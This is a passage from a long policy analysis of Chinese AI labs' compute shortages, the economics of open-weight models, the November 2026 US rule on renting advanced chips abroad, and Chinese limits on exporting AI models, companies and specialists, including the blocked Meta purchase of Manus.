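| Late March | DeepSeek | had an outage of almost 12 hours |
| April | Alibaba | stopped selling its basic coding package |
| 13 April | Zhipu | refunded coding subscribers |

Moonshot repeatedly restricted access to Kimi. Both Moonshot and MiniMax overloaded or suspended the interfaces through which other companies' software uses their models.

The platform firms were also short of compute, and Tencent and Baidu set quotas for heavy users of their clouds. Aiproem's contacts thought that a company like Baidu or ByteDance might have ten to twenty times as many chips as a start-up, but that its demand exceeded a start-up's by an even larger multiple. But a platform firm has more room to adjust than a lab with one main product, which has little other work to suspend. Alibaba's Qwen unit, for example, suspended non-essential work over the Spring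 Festival to free up chips for its models.

Labs also used their chips for more hours of the day. Some used them to serve users during the day and train models at night, when demand fell. Others queued less urgent jobs, so a user might wait an hour or two for the result. These measures help, but a lab without spare chips still has to turn away paying customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3.

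### How open weights help

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, which let other companies run the model on their own chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that an open release can "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Chan expected large hosting companies such as Databricks to offer K3. Developers could then build products on K3 even when Moonshot's own service is full.

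When another company hosts K3, that company collects the users' fees, which is a drawback for Moonshot. But K3 is too big for most customers to run themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 H20 chips, so a small company will usually pay someone else, quite possibly Moonshot, to run it. According to Sacra, the hardware requirements and K3's commercial licence can also make a ready-made service from a closed rival, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the simpler choice for some buyers.

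Moonshot earns its money from subscriptions and from charging developers by the token. K3 is expensive by Chinese standards, as Fortune's July prices show:

| Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | $4.40 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 |
| Claude Fable | $50 |

A lab that can't meet demand has little reason to cut prices. Still, Moonshot's $35 billion valuation in July was about 175 times the recurring revenue reported in May. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) points out that open-weight AI is losing money.

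Cloud companies may also pay for early access to an open-weight model to prepare their systems before its release. Aiproem heard that Tencent's cloud business pays DeepSeek around a billion yuan for this and that DeepSeek is very profitable. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's reported revenue of less than half a billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026.

### Zhipu and MiniMax on the stock market

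Zhipu and MiniMax raised money by listing in Hong Kong, which made them less dependent on large competitors for capital. In June 2026, Zhipu had a market value of $80 billion, while Moonshot was seeking a $30 billion valuation from private investors, according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026).

A stock market listing raises cash but does not guarantee a supply of chips. Zhipu began limiting its coding subscriptions in January, around the time it listed. Public shareholders can also sell at any time. When Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, Zhipu's shares fell by almost 30 per cent (Fortune (2026)). At Zhipu's June valuation, that would be a loss of about 24 billion dollars, more than Moonshot was worth in May.

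Zhipu's main customers in China are large organisations, and many of its contracts are government projects. Aiproem's contacts credit much of this to its chairman, Tang Jie, a professor who taught Moonshot's founder and has the standing to deal with officials. Abroad, Zhipu seeks government customers that don't want to depend entirely on American AI, for example in the Middle East. It reportedly believes that 20 to 30 per cent of the market will be open to Chinese suppliers. Such customers care more about stability than the newest model, which should make their demand for computing easier to plan for.

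MiniMax has chosen a riskier business. It wants to lead in models that handle images and video as well as text, but its competitor ByteDance offers similar tools for free in its Doubao app.

### Companies and universities that use others' models

A company can avoid the cost of training a large model by building on someone else's. The US coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for its simpler work. Thinking Machines, a US lab, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own model, Inkling.

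Other start-ups resell access to a model through a more convenient product. Lovart, which offers design software, reportedly buys credits for Google's image model at 20 to 30 per cent of face value and sells them at about 70 per cent, leaving it 40 to 50 dollars per 100 dollars of face value before its own costs. Lovart doesn't need a training cluster, but its business depends on Google continuing the discount and not building the same features.

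Universities and research institutes can also start from open weights, as the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute did with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Smaller groups can do similar work on smaller models using capacity from regional computing platforms.

### Consolidation

The cost of staying among the leading developers has risen quickly. In February 2024, Alibaba's billion-dollar round for Moonshot set a record for a Chinese AI start-up. DeepSeek raised about sixteen times as much in October 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot raised a combined total of roughly $29 billion in the rounds reported between May and October.

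Few start-ups can raise such sums, and aiproem describes many switching to specialised products. This fits the drop from more than 100 models at the 2025 Shanghai conference to far fewer in 2026. But the number of filed AI services keeps growing, so the consolidation mainly affects companies that train large general models rather than those that build products with them.

New developers of large models still appear, and most are established companies from other industries. Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi now compete with the labs, and they can buy chips with money from their main businesses.

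## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad

The Indonesian deal that Moonshot dropped was one of many that Chinese companies were negotiating in the autumn of 2026. US law prevented them from buying Nvidia's best chips but generally let them use those chips in foreign data centres. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, announced a rule that largely ends such use unless the US government grants a licence. The rule took effect three days later.

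### How renting stayed legal

BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Using a chip remotely therefore didn't require a licence, even when exporting the chip did. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need a licence to receive advanced chips, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy such a chip, but not to rent one in Malaysia.

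The Biden administration tried to change this in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. The rule also put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025)). Those controls reached cloud computing indirectly because, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, officials would have presumed that certain cloud services for Chinese customers led to an illegal export of model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, which reopened the gap. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it, including the controls on weights.

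BIS could have acted earlier by attaching conditions to its chip export licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. After Kimi K3 was released in July, BIS began to map how Chinese firms rented chips abroad (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access, and by early November Chinese firms were hurrying to secure computing capacity abroad (International Business Times, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas*, 2026).

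The announcement came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over a reported relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. US officials reportedly suspected Alice Huang of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denies. Megaspeed was under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with US computing power. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of 12 billion dollars in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the entity list. The affair may have hastened the rule, but BIS had been studying remote access since August.

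The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule but did not write it itself. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### What the rule requires

Suppose a Malaysian company orders Nvidia servers to rent to a Chinese lab. The seller now needs a US licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold depends on the amount of compute, so it can apply to inference as well as training. The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which could matter to ByteDance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the most detailed explanation.

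"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with:

- H100: 1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 chips
- B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, so the threshold is about 220 chips

Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take about 230 days to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Without a licence, a lab can still rent enough chips for experiments or a small service, but not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

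A lab could try to rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. The rule counts facilities networked to share work as one, so this helps only if the lab keeps the groups of chips separate. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate for "companies", while Wiley Rein refers to compute for "an entity". If the limit is combined, a large data centre could serve only a few small Chinese customers before it needed a licence.

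Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that want the next generation of Nvidia chips, but weaker for those that have finished buying. The rule also covers chips whose use changes after the sale, so an operator can't order servers for a local bank and later rent them to a Chinese lab. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of past deployments can be contested, which leaves operators unsure whether they could be penalised for old contracts.

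Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved, because the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, although the seller must report the transaction. A Malaysian data centre company therefore has to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need, as long as neither rents too much to Chinese customers.

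The rule is also stricter on foundries. US regulations already presumed that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry or packaging company showed otherwise. The new rule removes some ways of showing this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have an AI chip made abroad by describing it as another kind of chip.

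BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold to be one of the main subjects.

### How much compute is at stake

Kok and colleagues cite an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research that foreign data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. If Chinese firms lost all of it, domestic supply, which provides the other 70 per cent, would have to grow by 43 per cent (30 ÷ 70) to replace it. If they lost half, domestic supply would have to grow by 21 per cent.

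China's official AI computing capacity grew by 37 per cent in the first half of 2026. At that pace, growing by 43 per cent would take about seven months. The real delay would probably be longer, because much of the new capacity comes from weaker chips and companies were already counting on that growth for other work.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated the overseas compute before the rule appeared. The table compares its figures with two possible replacements.

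| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Overseas compute available to Chinese firms, end of 2026 | 1 million |
| The same at the end of 2027, as projected before the rule | 2.8 million |
| H200s held in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Huawei's production in 2026, as forecast by Epoch AI | 880,000 |

The H200s in Hong Kong could replace 60 per cent of the overseas compute, but only if Beijing approved the imports and Nvidia released the chips. Most of the potential loss is still to come, since the rule could stop Chinese firms from gaining 1.8 million H100-equivalents they had been expected to add in 2027.

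The two estimates are fairly consistent. If one million H100-equivalents are 30 per cent of the total, China has about 2.3 million at home, close to the higher reading of the official figures. But the 30 per cent share is only a rough guide, because estimates of China's compute vary widely, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses.

The loss could be smaller than these figures, because BIS may grant licences. But in the first weeks, suppliers cut off more than the rule requires. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

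### Platform firms and independent labs

The rule makes Chinese developers worse off as a group, but some could still improve their position relative to others. Platform firms seem most likely to do this, because they own data centres in China and can decide who uses them.

A hypothetical platform firm has 70,000 chips in China and rents another 30,000 abroad. It uses 80,000 itself and rents out 20,000 of the domestic ones to smaller companies. If it loses the foreign chips, it can take back those 20,000 as the contracts expire. Its own use would then fall by only an eighth, to 70,000, while the smaller companies would lose all the chips they rented from it.

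So far the platform firms mostly say the rule hurts them. They relied heavily on computing abroad, and Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, names Singapore and Malaysia among the locations. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres.

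Bankers stopped work on a 480-million-dollar loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, so the company may lose a large site. The loan would buy up to 12,000 B300s at 40,000 dollars each, more than fifty times the threshold. The rule can disrupt projects long before the February deadline, because a bank won't finance chips that may never arrive or may have no customer who can legally rent them.

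Lau had a reason to exaggerate the harm, since he would like Washington to relent, but he also had a reason to play it down to reassure shareholders. His warning is good evidence that the rule hurts Tencent, but it doesn't show whether Tencent loses more than Moonshot, which also lost a foreign deal that month and has no large data centres to fall back on.

Alibaba rents out computing power as well as using it. Revenue from its AI cloud and computing services grew by 53 per cent in the quarter before the rule, to nearly 61 billion yuan, and domestic demand for them should now increase. The prediction that platform firms will gain on independent labs is therefore plausible but unproven. Rental prices at Chinese cloud providers and the length of new contracts would test it better than executives' statements to investors. If Alibaba began to give Qwen chips that it had been renting to Moonshot,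 that would confirm the prediction for those two companies.

### The state's influence over supply

Renting abroad was the only large source of advanced computing that required neither import approval from the NDRC nor a share of SMIC's production. Companies that lose it must use imported chips, Chinese chips or domestic data centres. Chinese officials influence all three, so the US rule gives them more power over firms that need compute, even though the Chinese government did not want the rule.

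The rule gives the Chinese government more influence over companies but leaves China with less computing power overall, which makes the targets of AI Plus harder to reach. It also interferes with the government's plan to explore offshore computing infrastructure, set out in the 15th Five-Year Plan. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

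As of early December, no report shows officials using the new influence, for example by releasing H200s to favoured firms or attaching conditions to chip supplies. Officials also can't distribute chips that Nvidia refuses to ship. If the stock in Hong Kong enters the mainland, the list of buyers will be the best evidence of whether the state gained from the rule and what it wanted in return.

### Huawei and the smaller chipmakers

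More companies will want Huawei's chips. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Tao that companies would have to revise their plans to use the H200 for inference, and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

Huawei can't meet much of the extra demand yet, because it already sells all the chips it makes. Replacing one million H100-equivalents would take about fourteen months of its production at the 2026 rate. SMIC's factories are running at 98 per cent of capacity, according to an analyst at Maybank. In the short term, Huawei can raise prices or ask customers to commit earlier. In the longer term, it benefits because companies that used to train abroad on Nvidia chips now have a stronger reason to write software for Ascend.

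This gain is not secure either. The United States is considering further limits on sales of chipmaking equipment and AI memory to China, according to a Bloomberg item carried with Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026). Memory is Huawei's tightest constraint, so those limits could hurt the company more than the November rule helps it.

Investors were pessimistic about the smaller chip designers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that shares of Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads fell after the announcement, and that on 25 November the first three reached their lowest prices since listing. Investors therefore do not seem to have expected the loss of Nvidia chips to help every Chinese chipmaker.

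The foundry provisions are a likely reason. Biren replied that it already uses domestic companies for manufacturing and packaging. Iluvatar said its operations were normal. Enflame, another AI chipmaker, said it had a healthy order backlog and was developing cloud AI chips with domestic partners.

An unnamed analyst told Yicai Global that even designers with enough orders may have to reconsider when they can secure manufacturing and on what scale. Designers that lose a foreign foundry will join the queue at SMIC, where officials reportedly give Huawei priority. Huawei is therefore better placed to gain than the start-ups.

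### DeepSeek and state backing

DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to the Maybank analyst, which suggests that state shareholders don't protect a lab from shortages. In the Deccan Chronicle article, the news agency AFP names DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot among the labs that the restrictions could slow down.

DeepSeek's wait may partly reflect the size of its planned order, and it probably began before the rule. A fair test of the effect of state investors would compare this wait with that of a similar lab without them, but nobody has published such figures. For now, DeepSeek's advantage seems to be the money it raised in October, which it can spend on chips when they become available.

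### The case for and against the rule

Supporters of the rule argue that China cannot soon replace the computing power it loses. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese firms were expected to rent 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which is close to that amount, so export controls would achieve much less if these firms could still rent chips abroad.

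Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that democracies must stay ahead because powerful AI could let authoritarian governments repress their citizens on a new scale and change the balance of power between states. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so it would benefit commercially from the controls it supports.

Critics reply that controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry and give up a source of influence. Washington can end a rental contract more easily than it can recover a smuggled chip. A milder rule could have required data centres to identify their customers and report what they rented. ChinaTalk recommends this even if the government doesn't obstruct the rentals.

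Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates what the ratio of US compute to Chinese firms' compute would be under two policies. The looser policy lets Chinese firms rent chips through large US cloud companies. The stricter one enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
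|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese production, stricter controls leave the United States further ahead. But if strict controls cause that production to grow quickly, they should be compared with loose controls and slow growth. Both cases lead to a fivefold US lead in 2030, so strict controls would increase the lead for only a few years.

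The value of those years depends on whether AI systems will soon be able to build their successors. People who expect this to give the leader a decisive advantage have good reason to accept the drawbacks, while those who expect gradual progress should worry more about 2030. The evidence that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is weaker than critics suggest. Beijing was already restricting Nvidia imports and subsidising domestic chips before November, and more money can't quickly fix the shortage of machines and memory.

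### Enforcement

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). But some loopholes remain, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment thinks these companies have mostly preferred other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

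The rule also leaves Chinese models available. When a non-Chinese company runs an open-weight model such as Kimi for its own customers, the compute does not obviously go "to or for" a Chinese company. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure helps these models spread.

Smuggling is a larger problem. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's compute. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

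Countries record trade differently, so such mismatches are not proof. China lists goods by where they were made, and Taiwan by where it first ships them. Nanos and colleagues consider prices stronger evidence. The servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues estimate, partly from data they sell to subscribers, that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts.

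Companies that can no longer rent chips abroad have more reason to buy smuggled ones, so the rule will be much less effective if border enforcement stays weak. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls further if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy in which the administration commits fully to neither approach.

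### Limits on training from US models' answers

US developers are also trying to limit distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers. CNBC, as cited by Tao, reported that these efforts and the shortage of Nvidia chips could together widen the gap between the best US and Chinese models through 2027.

Price alone won't stop distillation. At Claude Fable's July price of $50 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $500,000, while renting 20,000 H200s for nine days at $2 an hour each would cost about $8.6 million.

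The November rule covers chips but not the answers AI models give, so developers have to look for suspicious accounts themselves. A competitor collecting answers as training data is hard to identify because it can resemble a business customer with heavy use, and it can buy access through an intermediary. Stricter limits on accounts also inconvenience honest customers.

A Chinese lab that loses access to US models can train on the outputs of a Chinese open-weight model instead, although a weaker model's outputs usually help less. Small labs would probably suffer most, since they are least able to afford the extra computing needed to make up for the loss. How much distillation has contributed to Chinese models is unknown, and the White House has not published evidence for its accusation against Moonshot. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown comes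 from a lack of chips and how much from lost access to US models.

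## Limits on people, companies and models leaving China

The Chinese government restricted what could leave China while the United States was restricting the chips that Chinese companies could use abroad. In April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to give up its purchase of Manus, an AI agent developed by a Chinese team. Chinese officials have also reportedly limited foreign travel by AI specialists, and they have proposed export controls on the most capable models.

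### The sale of Manus

Manus browses the web and writes reports for its users. According to *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis from Chambers, engineers at the Beijing company Butterfly Effect developed the early version, and a related company in Singapore operates the product. Manus launched in March 2025, and the US venture firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million investment. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, laid off much of its staff in China and stopped serving users there. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the companies never disclosed it.

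On paper, the deal was an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, but China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the purchase under Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions.

In March the NDRC summoned two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report in which three people said officials questioned the pair about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. They could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

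On 27 April the NDRC announced that its security review office had prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to revoke the deal (Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026)). The announcement was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It did not name Meta (OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)).

### The legal basis

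The government used its security review of foreign investment, which has been in force since January 2021. Under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, a foreign buyer must file for review before taking control of a Chinese business in "key technologies" or important internet services. Control can mean owning more than half the shares, or a smaller stake with enough votes to sway major decisions. If the purchase has already happened, officials can order the buyer to undo it. Their decision is final, and the companies can't appeal it to a court.

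It is less obvious why the purchase of a Singaporean company counted as an investment in China. Chambers reconstructs the likely argument. The research began in Beijing, and Xiao still owned 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025. Chinese law also covers "indirect" foreign investment. The NDRC prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than a named company, so it may have regarded the technology, the team and the move to Singapore as parts of one business. This argument is plausible, but the NDRC has not confirmed any of it.

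In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) suggests several motives, including fear of losing Chinese technology, data and engineers to an American competitor. Zhou also thinks the sale may have broken China's controls on technology exports, but there is little public evidence for that. The export list in force at the time covered AI interaction interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages, and nobody has shown that Manus's technology was. The commerce ministry had named export controls only as something to assess.

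State media presented the ban on the Manus acquisition as narrow. Yang (2026), in *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*, reports that the state broadcaster said the ban targeted "bathing-style" expansion abroad, in which a company washes off its Chinese origins. The commentary account Yuyuan Tantian made the same case in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*.

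Founders still can't tell how many Chinese connections a company may keep before a foreign sale becomes risky. Manus had moved its headquarters and closed its Chinese service, but this did not remove the risk. The authorities have also investigated whether other AI start-ups that moved abroad broke export control law, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In June 2026 the authorities issued wider rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

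### Has Tencent bought Manus?

Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by mid-June, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). On 11 August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again. It planned to delete data that some users had created since the day of the sale, and gave them until 23 August to make copies (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

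Three days later *Nikkei Asia* reported that Tencent would buy shares from Meta and become the largest shareholder in Manus. According to ifeng's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), the venture firms HongShan and ZhenFund would buy the rest, and the three would together pay about what Meta had paid. In July, a person familiar with the matter had told another Chinese outlet that regulators were leading the change and that Tencent would hold only a minority. Both accounts can be true because the largest shareholder can own less than half.

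So Tencent has not bought the whole company, and it may not have completed even the smaller purchase. In early September the founders were back in control and the ownership was still unsettled, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

The reported price looks low. Manus's annual recurring revenue was about 100 million dollars when Meta bought it and 400 to 500 million by June 2026:

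- price when Meta bought it: $2 billion ÷ $100 million = 20 times revenue
- reported price for the new buyers: $2 billion ÷ $400–500 million = 4 to 5 times revenue

Meta's advertising system had helped Manus grow, so some of its revenue may not last. Even so, a government order apparently gave a Chinese platform firm the chance to buy into a fast-growing company at the previous year's price.

### Travel limits

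Reports of travel limits for AI specialists go back to early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model made the lab famous. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the lab.

The limits reportedly widened in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that government agencies had begun to require some specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before any foreign trip. The requirement applied to people in advanced AI work whom the agencies considered strategically important. The sources were unnamed, and Reuters could not immediately verify the account (Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas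 Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026)).

| Reported | People affected | Limit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | avoid the United States | official advice |
| March 2025 | some DeepSeek staff | hand in passports to High-Flyer | company policy |
| March 2026 | two Manus founders | stay in China during the review | official instruction, legal form disputed |
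| May 2026 | selected staff at private AI firms | get approval before foreign trips | official requirement, no published rule |

China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they decide the trip could endanger national security. Accounts of AI specialists mostly describe less formal restrictions. Chambers notes that even for the Manus founders, the *Wall Street Journal* described guidance rather than a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

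The distinction may have made little difference to the founders, because the NDRC was deciding their company's future and they had good reason not to defy it. It matters more for ordinary staff, because an engineer can escape a company policy by resigning, but an official approval requirement may still apply in the next job. The categories can also overlap, since a company may collect passports because an official asked it to. No one has published the number of people affected or how often officials refuse a trip.

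### The July talks on models

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that officials had met leading AI companies over the previous month to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and the NDRC, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) attended. Two of Reuters' three unnamed sources said the talks covered both closed and open models. Any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether officials would adopt them.

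Two further ideas, according to one source, were to treat the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law and to restrict who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that the ministry was also consulting companies about tighter export controls on AI and chip technology (Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026)). According to *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026), model weights, training data and chip designs were all under consideration.

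Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. In June, Washington had ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Mythos and its sister model, Fable. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a similar power over its own companies' models. That explains the timing better than fear of an attack. Keeping Chinese models at home would not protect Chinese software from Mythos, but it would stop foreigners from obtaining a Chinese equivalent.

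These reports could be consistent with what Chinese leaders and labs were saying in public, because officials can consult companies about future limits without asking anyone to close a current model. Xi Jinping praised openness in AI that same month, and lab leaders in Shanghai said nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing weights. Reuters did not name DeepSeek or Moonshot among the companies at the meetings, so some lab leaders may have known little about them.

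### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November.

Companies could not export the prohibited technologies, which include AI that writes and mutates malicious code and the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). They would need a licence to export the restricted technologies, such as AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

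A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Selling the use of a model that stays in China does not count:

| How people abroad get a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) | no licence |
| as a lightweight version on their own device | no licence |
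| as an open-source release | licence, normally automatic |
| from the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | licence, can be automatic |
| installed on other servers abroad | licence |

Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, so officials could control an open model only before its first publication. An automatic licence would hardly slow a lab down, but the lab would still have to apply, and the ministry could later tighten the approval process.

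According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the tests for large-model technology include any of the following: at least 10²⁶ operations of training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments. Few Chinese models are likely to meet the first test soon. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about a tenth as much training, and 20,000 H200s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need almost five months:

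10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

The other two tests matter more for now. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is large enough to meet the second test, though its published weights are exempt. The third test depends on assessments of performance, use or efficiency, which the draft does not identify. A small but unusually efficient model might meet it, so a lab can't be sure in advance whether it needs a licence.

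One part of the plan applied immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. They must register if they license the technology for use abroad or if a foreign company gains control of its owner, a case that closely resembles the Manus sale. The old list apparently did not cover Manus's technology, but the new one includes some agent technology, so officials would probably learn of a similar sale before it happened.

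### Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two releases that autumn help test whether labs close their models for political or commercial reasons. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the draft, and published the weights on 4 November. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing its weights.

A general political ban would have stopped Moonshot too. Officials also cannot have thought K3.1 Pro too minor to matter, because by early December it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

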